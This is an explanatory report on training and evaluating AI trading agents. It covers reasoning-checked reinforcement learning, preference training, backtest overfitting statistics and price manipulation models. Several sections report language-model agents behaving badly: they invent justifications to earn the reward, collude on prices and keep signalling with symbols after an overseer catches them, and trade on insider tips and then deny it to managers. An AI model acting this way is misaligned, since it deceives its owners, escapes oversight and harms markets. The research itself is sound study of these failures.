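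The training algorithm, GRPO, has no critic. It generates eight answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. It scores all eight on the same ten days, so a general rise in the market doesn't make every answer more likely.

Realised returns are a very noisy reward. Sun and colleagues write r = r* + ξ, where r* is the return that the reasoning justifies and ξ is luck. Suppose good reasoning adds 0.2% to the return over ten days, while luck has a standard deviation of 6%. A well-reasoned trade then makes money only about 51% of the time, and it takes around 3,600 independent trades before the average gain is twice its standard error. The training year contained only about 24 separate ten-day periods. Pairing each day with 15 investment styles gives the model more examples without adding any market history.

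When training covers few periods, the easiest way for a model to earn the reward is to learn which shares rose during the training year, choose them regardless of the news, and invent a justification. These choices are profitable on the training data, but the profit does not depend on the model's reasoning.

### The process check and the asymmetric gate

Sun and colleagues therefore score the reasoning as well as the return. A search step first finds the passages that mention each chosen share and keeps those most relevant to the answer, which cuts the text to be judged to about 10,000 tokens. A second language model, the judge, then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

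- whether the evidence supports the reasoning
- whether the decision follows from the reasoning
- whether the evidence supports the decision.

The average of the three scores is s. Suppose the news reports falling sales, but the model writes that sales are rising and buys the share. The scores might be 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, so s would be 0.4. The second score is high because the purchase follows from the false claim.

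The table shows four formulas for combining s with the return r, in percentage points, for a gain and a loss of 4%.

| Reward | Gain, s = 1 | Gain, s = 0 | Loss, s = 1 | Loss, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| r × s | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| r + 2s (fixed bonus) | 6 | 4 | −2 | −4 |
| r(0.5 + s) for gains, r(2 − s) for losses (asymmetric gate) | 6 | 2 | −4 | −8 |

Multiplying the reward by the reasoning score s encourages unsupported reasoning on losing trades, because a low s shrinks the penalty to zero. When Sun and colleagues trained a model this way, s averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. The asymmetric gate removes this incentive because a higher s always raises the reward. With the gate, s averaged 0.966 on losing trades.

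The gate also changes the agent's appetite for risk, an effect that Sun and colleagues do not discuss. When s is 1, gains are multiplied by 1.5 and losses by 1, so a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing 4% has an average reward of +1. The formula weights gains and losses equally only when s is 0.75. The reward therefore favours volatile shares when the model's reasoning is well supported.

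### What the check changed

Sun and colleagues trained each version with five seeds on data from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested it on the following four months. They also tested the models on US shares, which were not in the training data.

| Model | Return, China | s, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | s, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6% | 0.90 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 0.77 |
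| Trained on return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 22.5% | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% | 0.96 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Asymmetric gate | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone cut s by half, but the Chinese returns were almost the same as with the gate, so an owner who looked only at those returns would not have noticed the drop. This is the clearest finding in the study, though it is partly a result of the training setup, because the gated model was trained on the same kind of score used in the test.

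The evidence that better reasoning leads to better trading is much weaker. The gated model earned more in the US than the one trained on returns alone, but its results had a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, and the model with no training did better than both. In China, the share index had a higher Sharpe ratio (3.31) than any of the trained models. The check can establish that a trade follows from the news but not that the news predicts the price. A well-argued trade that succeeds by luck still earns the full bonus.

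The judge is also a proxy. When the judge read the full text instead of the selected passages, the trained model's return fell to 26.5% and s fell to 0.81. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed step and left open whether the model would learn to fool the judge in a longer run.

### Training on preferences

Another approach trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *FinDPO* (Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic, 2025) used this approach to teach a model to label financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The preferred answer was the label in an existing dataset, and the rejected answer was the model's own wrong label or, if the model had answered correctly, a random wrong label.

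The method, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

L = −ln σ(β[ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)]),

where p₁ and p₂ are the new model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, q₁ and q₂ are the original model's, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If training moves the preferred label from 0.5 to 0.8 and the rejected one from 0.4 to 0.1, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.605.

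The preferences concern the tone of a text, and nothing in this formula refers to profit or risk. A GPT model labelled the dataset that supplied almost half of the examples. The trading objective is in a separate rule, which each day buys the 35% of companies with the most positive news and sells short the 35% with the most negative. After training, the model always gave its chosen label a probability of 1.0, so the rule could not rank companies with the same label until Iacovides and colleagues rescaled the probabilities.

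They report an annual return of 112% before trading costs and 67% after a cost of 5 basis points, with Sharpe ratios of 3.41 and 2.03. But the test appears to credit each position with the return for the day the article came out. The same researchers later retested the model in *FinSMART*, buying at the next day's opening price, and got a Sharpe ratio of 1.12, compared with 1.09 for the S&P 500. The change in timing probably explains much of the drop, though the retest also covers a shorter period. In one news source, the gap in returns between companies with positive and negative articles was 5.0 percentage points on the day of publication and 0.3 the day after.

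*FinSMART* replaces the labels with market outcomes. The model scores +2 for the right direction, −1.5 for the opposite direction, −1 for a missed move or a false alarm, and +0.1 for correctly staying neutral. A move counts only if the share beats or trails the market by more than 0.5%. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of beating the market by that much, a 10% chance of trailing it by that much and a 60% chance of doing neither. Answering "positive" scores −0.15 on average and "neutral" scores −0.34, so the model should answer "positive" even though "neutral" is most likely to be correct. *FinSMART* uses this asymmetry to stop the model from answering "neutral" to everything. The reward is also the same for a rise of 1% as for a rise of 20%.

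*FinSMART* had a Sharpe ratio of 1.97 in the next-day test. However, its training reward used same-day returns, so it learned to recognise news that moves prices, and it can profit only if part of the move is left for the next morning.

### When the prompt is the objective

The same model can trade very differently depending on its instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which GPT-4o played every trader. The prompts described different types of trader, such as a value investor who buys undervalued assets, a market maker, an optimist and a speculator. The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that they try to follow instructions accurately rather than maximise profit by default.

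The share in this market paid an expected dividend of $1.40 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was 1.40/0.05 = $28. When trading started at $14, the price rose towards $28. When trading started at $56, the price stayed far above $28 for all 15 rounds. The prompt made two of the eight traders optimists and none pessimists, and the rules banned short selling, so the bubble may have come from the developer's choice of characters rather than from a bias in the model.

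Small changes in wording or settings can have large effects on how language models trade. Vidler found that even a slight aversion to trading built into the language model stopped trading completely. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), models relied mostly on their private information instead of following the crowd, but explicit guidance could make them herd.

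### Sellers under pressure

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions affect collusion. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded for 30 rounds. Each unit cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They prompted every agent to maximise its company's profit.

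In some sessions, the sellers could send each other messages. Some of these sessions included a warning that a regulator was monitoring the messages and would revoke the licence of any seller caught colluding. In others, the chief executive told sellers that management was tracking each seller's average trade price and would decommission those that failed to keep healthy margins. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin.

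| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Messages led to more coordination and higher asking prices, although the average trade price was not clearly above $90. Urgency had a much stronger effect, which the warning about oversight barely reduced. The target in the urgent message was the average price per trade, a proxy for profit, and the sellers achieved a high average by trading less. Total profit did not rise, and although the profit figures are uncertain, there is no sign that the owner benefited from the pressure.

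Not all of the high prices are evidence of collusion. As Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge, a seller told to protect its margin may refuse to lower its price without any agreement with the others. The sellers' messages are more direct evidence. After an overseer caught the sellers colluding, they could send no more than five characters, and some sent single symbols such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest which way prices should go.

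### The insider-trading experiment

The best-known test of a language-model trader under pressure dates from 2023, when Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trading agent at an investment firm, with simulated tools and no real money. Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* describes three sources of pressure: a manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a much better quarter, the agent failed to find low- and medium-risk trades, and a colleague predicted a downturn. The agent then received a tip about an unannounced merger and a reminder that management disapproved of insider trading.

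GPT-4 bought the shares in about 75% of runs. In about 78% of those runs, its report to the manager omitted the tip, so it both traded on the tip and hid the reason in about 58% of all runs. When the manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it denied this about 88% of the time. Its private reasoning sometimes included explicit plans to lie. Nobody had told it to trade on the tip or to conceal it. The researchers also removed individual sources of pressure and changed the instructions. According to Agrawal and colleagues, both the insider trading and the concealment became more frequent as pressure increased.

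In *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, the research group Aithos repeated the scenario with seven newer models, using 36 rewordings and 300 trials of each. The GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, always refused. The Llama 3.3, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen models sometimes made the trade, and how often they did so depended on details that should not matter. Llama 3.3 broke the rule in 43% of trials when its employer was called Meridian Partners and in 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management.

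Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, compared single agents with teams of three, using seven open models, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure. Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. They made the trade and then kept up the deception under questioning in 31.0% and 62.2% of runs respectively, so about 88% of the single agents that traded lied to the end, compared with 91% of the teams. Working in a team mainly made the trade more likely and had little effect on the lying that followed. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers divided the work, since one team member's job was to pass on relevant "public and private market signals".

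Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the teams' rate of illegal trades fell from 68% to 37%. They then had each model write its own answers and trained it to match the word probabilities of a small, honesty-trained model. This cut the teams' persistent deception from 80% to 3% when the company was threatened with collapse and the models were instructed to act ethically.

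### Do role-played scenarios matter?

One objection to these tests is that their scenarios are contrived. Fortune (2025) reported that such deception appeared only when researchers stress-tested models with extreme scenarios. A real trading desk would rarely face a failing company, a fruitless search and a well-timed tip all at once, and a model may treat the scenario as fiction. The Aithos results strengthen the objection in one respect, because if a company's name can change the rate by 45 percentage points, no single test rate can predict how often a deployed agent would break the law.

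Owners write their own prompts, so deployed agents receive many different wordings, and an owner can't know in advance which of them will lead to a violation. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports that 3,505 user-funded agents, all running Qwen3-235B, traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. That model was one of the four that sometimes traded on the tip in Aithos's tests. This shows that people give such models real money and their own instructions, though not that any of the 3,505 agents misbehaved.

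A violation in a staged test is therefore good evidence that a model's training has not ruled the behaviour out, but it doesn't show reliably how often the behaviour will happen. Finding no violations in about 10,800 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3 in 10,000, and that limit applies only to situations like the one tested. Models can also recognise a test, or a scenario they read about in training. Aithos expected the published wording to produce fewer violations for this reason, but it produced more in the four models that broke the rule.

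A developer can test an agent with many unpublished rewordings of its prompt, including prompts written by its users, and look at the worst result as well as the average. A hard limit in the firm's order system is safer still, because the system can reject any order for shares on the compliance staff's restricted list, however the prompt is worded.

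## Testing whether the profit is real

After training, a developer usually has an agent that made money in a backtest, a test of its trading rule on past market data. The profit may come from a good rule, but it may also come from luck, a rising market or trading costs that were set too low in the simulator. If the agent uses a language model, the model may have memorised what prices did. No single test can check for all of these.

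### Seven tests in order

The cheapest tests come first, because an agent that fails them isn't worth risking money on.

| Test | What a good result argues against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched data: one run on a final period that played no part in training or selection | The agent only fitted the data it had seen | Luck, or a final period that happens to suit the agent |
| Walk-forward: train on some years, test on the next, move forward and repeat | The profit depends on one split of the data | History happened only once, in one order |
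| Simple benchmarks, such as buying and holding | The agent only followed a rising market | Luck |
| Harsher costs | The profit exists only because simulated trades are too cheap | Other traders' reactions |
| Several seeds and market periods | One lucky training run, or one favourable kind of market | Conditions that are missing from the data |
| Paper trading: live prices, simulated orders | Information from the future reached the agent | Orders that a real exchange would not fill |
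| Small live trading | Real fills, fees and delays wipe out the profit | Market impact at full size, and rare crashes |

An agent can beat the market without any skill by taking more market risk. To check for this, developers fit the equation

R − F = α + β(M − F) + noise,

where R is the agent's return, M the market's, F the risk-free rate, β the agent's beta and α the return that market exposure doesn't explain. If the market returns 14%, the risk-free rate is 3% and β is 1.2, exposure alone should earn 3 + 1.2 × 11 = 16.2%. An agent that returned 15% beat the market and still has an α of −1.2%.

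The cost test can start by dividing the agent's yearly return before costs by its yearly turnover, which gives the trading cost that would wipe out the profit. Suppose an agent earns 12% a year before costs and trades 40 times the value of its account in that year. A cost of 0.1% per dollar traded would reduce its return to 8%, and a cost of 0.3% would reduce it to zero. The developer then has to be confident that the true cost is well below 0.3%.

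*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) raises five objections to relying on a test with historical data set aside during development. If the data are public, the developer has probably used them already. Even if not, experienced developers remember how markets moved in those years, which can influence their designs. A short test period can lead to rejecting a good strategy or supporting a bad one, and the paper cites advice against setting aside test data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations in total, or about 20 years of data for an agent that trades weekly. A longer test period leaves less data for training, and the data lost are often the most recent. Finally, the result means little unless we know how many agents the developer tried first.

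### A selection test becomes a second proxy

Suppose a developer trains 100 agents and deploys the one with the highest Sharpe ratio in a test year. That Sharpe ratio becomes a second proxy objective, in addition to the reward that shaped each agent, because it determines which agent trades.

Part of the winning score is luck. Suppose the agents' true Sharpe ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and luck over one year adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 100 scores should then be about 2.8, but the winner's true Sharpe ratio should be only about 0.57. Choosing the winner is still better than choosing at random, but it is a mistake to expect it to score 2.8 again.

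Selection also favours agents that exploit a flaw in the test. If the simulator fills limit orders too easily, the agent that depends most on those fills may rank first. A longer test in the same simulator reduces the effect of luck but does not fix this problem.

### The best of many worthless agents

In the worst case, none of the agents has any skill. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how good the best of them should look:

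1. With q returns a year for y years, an annual Sharpe ratio S has a standard error of about √[(1 + S²/2q)/y]. If the true ratio is zero, this is 1/√y, which is 1 for a one-year test.
2. The scores of N independent worthless agents then behave like N draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All N fall below x with probability Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one does. For large N, this is close to exp(−N[1 − Φ(x)]).
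3. Let b be the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, and c the level it exceeds with probability 1/(Ne), where e is about 2.718. Near b, the tail of the curve shrinks by a factor of about e over each distance c − b.
4. The best score therefore falls below b + (c − b)z with probability of about exp(−e⁻ᶻ). The average z under this distribution is 0.577, so the expected best score is

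E ≈ b + 0.577(c − b).

If all the agents have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of them should still show a positive one. For 10 agents, b is 1.28 and c is 1.79, so the best should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.57. For 100 agents, b is 2.33 and c is 2.68, so the best should show about 2.53. For 1,000 agents, the best should show about 3.25.

Testing over y years divides these figures by √y. With five years of data, the expected best ratio reaches 1 after 45 independent attempts; with two years, it takes seven. More frequent data doesn't help, because q drops out of the standard error when the true ratio is zero. A year of five-minute returns therefore leaves as much uncertainty about a worthless agent as a year of daily returns.

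Attempts in a real search are rarely independent. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, holding period, loss limit and direction of the bet. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search put the chance of a true ratio below zero at less than 1%. By the formula, the best of about 100 independent attempts should have a ratio of 1.27 over four years. The 8,800 versions overlapped so much that they were equivalent to far fewer independent attempts, but still enough to produce a high ratio by chance.

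Overfitting can also produce an agent that does worse than one with no edge. In simulations of strategies whose gains tended to reverse, the best performers in the first half became the worst in the second, so a developer would have done better picking a strategy at random than picking the first-half winner.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected best score into a test:

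DSR = Φ( (S − S₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − aS + ¼(k − 1)S²) ).

S is the chosen agent's Sharpe ratio per period, not annualised, and T is the number of returns. S₀, the score to beat, is E times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all attempts. The skewness a is negative when extreme losses outweigh extreme gains. The kurtosis k is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

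Suppose an agent's returns are normally distributed, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over 252 trading days, so S is 0.126. Suppose also that the annual Sharpe ratios of all attempts have a standard deviation of 1. If the developer tried only this agent, S₀ is zero and the DSR is 98%. The DSR falls to 66% if the agent was the best of 10 attempts, and to 30% if it was the best of 100. With a single attempt, changing the skewness to −1 and the kurtosis to 10 lowers the DSR only from 98% to 97%, so in this example the number of attempts matters far more than the shape of the return distribution.

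The DSR is a confidence level, so a value of 66% does not mean that the agent has a 66% chance of being skilled. That chance also depends on how common skilled agents are. The formula treats returns as independent over time and needs an accurate count of independent attempts, which developers often estimate by grouping agents with similar returns. If some agents really are better than others, their scores vary more, and the correction may be too large. The DSR also can't detect a simulator that gives every agent the same false profit.

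### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often the selection procedure picks an agent that later does worse than the median. fynance's *pbo*, a function in a finance software library, calculates it as follows:

1. Split the test history into 16 consecutive blocks.
2. Use eight blocks for selection and the other eight for checking. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
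3. For each split, find the best agent in the selection half and its rank among all the agents in the checking half.
4. Count the share of splits in which that agent ranks below the median.

With 50 agents, for example, a winner that later finishes 31st counts as overfitting. If all the agents are equally worthless and luck doesn't carry over from one half to the other, the result should be about 50%.

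The method makes no assumption about how the agents work or how their returns are distributed, but it does assume that different parts of the history are comparable. Because it uses only ranks, it can give a low probability of overfitting when every agent loses money. A developer can also lower the probability by adding some obviously bad agents, which makes it easier for the winner to stay above the median. The blocks must be new to the agents. If they trained on all 16, an agent that memorised them best would win both halves, and the procedure would miss the overfitting.

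### A correction applied to reinforcement learning

Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, made an early attempt to apply this method to learned trading agents. They used five-minute prices of ten cryptocurrencies, with 87 days for training and 58 for the final test. They divided the training period into five parts, then trained on three and validated on the other two, in all ten possible splits. For each algorithm, they tried 50 of the 2,700 possible combinations of settings.

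They chose 50 attempts because that gives a more than 90% chance of finding at least one combination in the best 5%. But more attempts also make it more likely that the best result is partly luck. If no agent had any skill and their results were independent, the best of the 50 should still show an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 4.7 over 87 days.

Gort and colleagues rejected any agent whose estimated probability of overfitting was 10% or more. The first three agents in the table used their validation method. The other two used PPO with two common alternatives, one with a single validation period and the other with ordinary cross-validation.

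| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Decision | Return in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.0% | Accept | −35.0% |
| TD3 | 9.6% | Accept | −59.1% |
| SAC | 21.3% | Reject | −59.5% |
| PPO, single validation period | 17.5% | Reject | −49.4% |
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | Accept | −55.5% |

An equal-weighted portfolio lost 47.8% over the same 58 days, during which the market crashed twice. Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents did better, but this holds only for the main PPO agent. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than an agent they rejected, and TD3 passed the overfitting test but then lost almost as much as SAC.

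The comparison with the market is also flawed because the agents sold everything when an index of crypto volatility exceeded 90.1. The researchers set that level using the two crashes in the test period, so the agents had information that no trader would have had in advance. The 10% threshold is a choice about how much overfitting to tolerate, although the paper treats it as the error rate of a statistical test.

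### Twenty years instead of two months

Luck tends to affect the results of a longer test less. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a backtesting program that covers US shares from 2004 to 2024, including companies that later left the exchange. Omitting these companies causes survivorship bias, because the tested strategy then never holds a company that fails.

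In one test, FINSABER picked five random S&P 500 shares each year, 91 different shares in all. The table shows averages over shares and years for two language-model traders (FinMem and FinAgent), four reinforcement-learning agents and two simple alternatives. ARIMA is a standard statistical formula that forecasts a price from its past values.

| Trader | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
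|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 35.1% |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 21.7% |
| PPO | 3.3% | 0.18 | 18.4% |
| TD3 | 3.7% | 0.17 | 14.5% |
| SAC | 1.4% | 0.10 | 16.1% |
| A2C | 1.9% | 0.09 | 9.2% |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 28.1% |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 24.2% |

None of the learned agents matched buying and holding on return or Sharpe ratio, although the reinforcement-learning agents had much smaller drawdowns. Li, Kim and colleagues mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might improve those agents. For each language-model trader, they calculated a less than 0.1% chance of seeing such a large gap from buying and holding if there were no real difference. That figure is probably too low, because shares tend to rise and fall together and so don't provide independent evidence.

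Neither language-model trader had a statistically significant α, but this doesn't prove that α was zero. When FINSABER chose shares that had recently risen, FinAgent's α was 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.35. That implies a standard error of about 7 points, so even a true α of 10% would probably have gone undetected.

The researchers also conclude that these traders are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. They have little evidence for the second claim, because they define a bear market as a calendar year in which the S&P 500 falls by at least 20%, and 2008 appears to be the only such year in the data.

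### When the model remembers the test

A language model used in a backtest already contains information about the past from its training text. If that text includes an article about Nvidia's shares soaring in 2023, the model can recommend buying Nvidia in a simulated January 2023. Removing future data from the simulator does not help, because the information is inside the model. Removing company names and dates makes recall harder, but the rest of a news story may still identify the company and the year.

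*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in four ways. It first ran five published trading systems, all using GPT-4o, on Nasdaq 100 shares in two half-year periods. The first was in 2021, before the model's training data ended in October 2023, and the second was in late 2024. The market rose by about the same amount in both (13.8% and 13.4%), but in the later period the systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

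All five systems did worse, as contamination would predict, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A Sharpe ratio from half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such ratios has a standard error of about 2. The five systems also share a model and a market, so the same bad luck may have affected them all. Two periods in which the market rises by the same amount overall can still favour different strategies.

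In the second test, the researchers changed the systems' inputs, for example by removing news or replacing prices with random ones. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Memorisation could explain this, but so could a tendency to give one answer most of the time. A model that answers "buy" 80% of the time, "hold" 10% and "sell" 10%, regardless of its inputs, would repeat its answer 66% of the time even if it had memorised nothing. Running the same test on data from after October 2023 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

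The most direct evidence of memory comes from 2,000 questions about prices and market events between January 2022 and June 2023. Three models averaged 85% on share prices, where only answers within 1% of the correct price earned full marks, and 90% on price trends. This shows that the models have the information, but not how much they use it when they trade.

Finally, Li, Zeng and colleagues deliberately contaminated two small models by training them on market data from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on the first half of 2022, which the training data included, rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. Accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. A developer who tested only on that period in 2022 would have seen a large improvement, even though the models had become worse at forecasting.

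FINSABER's tests also fall almost entirely within the period that GPT-4o's training data covers. Memory of that period should have helped the language-model traders, so their poor results, if anything, overstate their skill. A good result from the same test would be much harder to interpret, because it could come from either memory or skill.

Li, Zeng and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to have the model write trading code that takes only current data as input. The model can still use hindsight when deciding what kind of rule to write. Testing only on data from after the model's training is safer, but only a few months of such data exist for a new model, and the clean test period starts again whenever the developer upgrades the model.

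### Live contests

Live trading removes this kind of contamination, because nobody has written about tomorrow's prices yet. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives the spread of fixed tests into training data as a reason for its contest, Alpha Arena. According to blocmates' *nof1.ai Introduces Alpha Arena, a Platform for AI-Powered Trading Competitions* (2025), the contest started on 17 October 2025 and gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. They all worked from the same set of prompts, as Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports. It ended 17 days later with these balances, from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

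| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money, which shows that these models with these prompts could take dangerous amounts of risk. The ranking is much weaker evidence about skill, because an annualized Sharpe ratio measured over 17 days has a standard error of about 4.6, and the best of six traders with no skill should show a ratio of about 6. DeepSeek led earlier in the contest with a gain of 46%, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, but finished with a gain of 5%.

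*Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports that the organisers accept the returns may reflect chance and planned longer tests with several prompts per model. More prompts would show whether the wording caused a result, but only longer tests would cover more market history. The 3,505 user-funded agents that traded for 21 days in early 2026 also covered only a single three-week period.

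A newer contest, Agentic Trader, runs in the live foreign-exchange market. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes agents that researchers at HKU Business School entered, based on ten model families including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi. Among ten traders with no skill, the best should still have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.1 after three months, by chance.

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 must trade live for about four years before that ratio is twice the standard error of its estimate. A strategy with a true ratio of 2 needs about one year. Few developers will wait that long, and the model may be obsolete by then. A few weeks of live trading are better suited to checking things that happen on every trade, such as whether orders fill at the prices the simulator predicted.

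### Different metrics, different winners

In FINSABER's test on shares that had recently risen, a different trader came first on each of four metrics. FinAgent had the highest annual return (14.0%), ARIMA the highest Sharpe ratio (0.54) and SAC the smallest maximum drawdown (12.2%). XGBoost, a machine-learning forecaster, had the highest Sortino ratio (1.53). A researcher who favoured any of these traders could choose a metric that put it first.

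The order of calculation can change which strategy ranks higher. In this test, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.38 and FinAgent 0.10. Those are averages of separate ratios for each share and year. A rough calculation that instead takes each strategy's average annual return, subtracts the 3% risk-free rate and divides by average volatility reverses the ranking, giving FinAgent about 0.36 and buying and holding about 0.18.

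The choice of test dates can also reverse whether an agent beats buying and holding. On Tesla shares, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 1.39 over about six months in 2022 and 2023, compared with −0.34 for buying and holding. Over the longer history, FinAgent's ratio was 0.55, compared with 0.63 for buying and holding.

Li, Kim and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which FinMem's return on Microsoft shares fell from 23% to −22% when the test ended two months later. But the two figures come from separate papers, and Microsoft's shares rose during those two months, so the later end date alone probably doesn't explain the loss. The two runs may have differed in other ways.

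### What to fix before the first run

A developer can remove much of this freedom by writing a short plan before training:

1. Choose one metric for selection and write out its formula, including the risk-free rate and the order of averaging. Other measures, such as drawdown, can serve as limits that the agent must meet.
2. Fix the test dates, trading costs and benchmark.
3. Fix the number of candidates. Twenty combinations of settings, five seeds and ten checkpoints make 1,000 candidates. Averaging the scores of the five seeds and using only the last checkpoint leaves 20.
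4. Calculate the score that luck alone should produce. Over five years, the best of 1,000 independent worthless candidates should reach a Sharpe ratio of about 1.45, and the best of 20 about 0.85. The chosen agent has to beat this score by a clear margin.
5. Record every run, including failed and abandoned ones, so that anyone can recalculate the correction.
6. Use the final data once. If the agent fails and the developer changes it, the next test needs new data.

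As LeCompte explains in *Sharper Sharpe Ratio?*, Bailey and Lopez de Prado also suggest a rule for stopping the search early. The developer lists the reasonable candidates, tests a random 37% of them, then keeps testing until one beats all the earlier ones. With 100 candidates, the search still takes 74 tests on average, which lowers the expected best score of worthless candidates only from 2.53 to about 2.42. Starting with a shorter list lowers that score more.

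The strictest test plan uses data that do not exist yet. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. This kept them from adjusting the strategy or choosing the test period after seeing the prices.

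## Testing whether the agent moves prices to its own advantage

An agent can beat its benchmarks, stay profitable under higher trading costs and make money in live trading while still manipulating the market. Its reward is the same whether its account gains $100 because a company reports strong sales or because its own orders pushed the price up. Tests of whether the profit is real can't detect the manipulation, because the profit is real in both cases, so the developer has to find out where it comes from.

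### What counts as manipulation

In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone fills them. A large false order to buy makes demand look stronger than it is, and the spoofer sells to traders who react to it. In a pump-and-dump, the owner of an asset makes false or exaggerated claims to raise its price, then sells. Researchers also use the term when the owner raises the price by buying more of the asset.

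Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, study a trader whose only special knowledge of an asset is how trades move its price. They define price manipulation as a round trip with positive expected profit after costs, where a round trip is a series of trades that leaves the trader with no net purchase or sale. This definition doesn't require deception or intent, so it applies easily to a program, although market-abuse law often depends on intent.

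Huberman and Stanzl proved that if permanent impact depends on trade size in the same way at all times, it must be proportional to size, or a trader could earn unlimited expected profits from round trips, with an unlimited Sharpe ratio. Temporary impact can take other shapes.

### A profitable round trip in a simple model

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, use a version of the Almgren–Chriss model in which permanent impact is not proportional to size. The agent has 21 steps and must start and end with no position. At step t it trades v units, with v positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, at a price of

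S + κv,

where S is the market price before the trade. The trade then moves the market price permanently by θ|v|^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale, and random noise with standard deviation σ is added. The settings are θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1.

With an exponent of 0.1, small trades have a large effect for their size. A purchase of 0.07 units raises the price 77% as much as a purchase of one unit. If impact were proportional to size, it would raise the price only 7% as much.

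Suppose the agent buys a units at each of the first 20 steps and sells everything at the last step. Its expected profit has three parts:

1. The sale comes after 20 price rises, so the agent receives 20a × 20θa^δ more than it would have at the starting price. This is 400θa^(1+δ).
2. The purchases become more expensive as the price rises. The first comes before any rise and the twentieth after 19 of them, which adds (0 + 1 + … + 19)θa^(1+δ), or 190θa^(1+δ), to the agent's costs.
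3. Temporary impact costs κa² for each purchase and κ(20a)² for the sale, a total of 420κa².

The expected profit is therefore

210θa^(1+δ) − 420κa² = 0.021a^1.1 − 0.126a².

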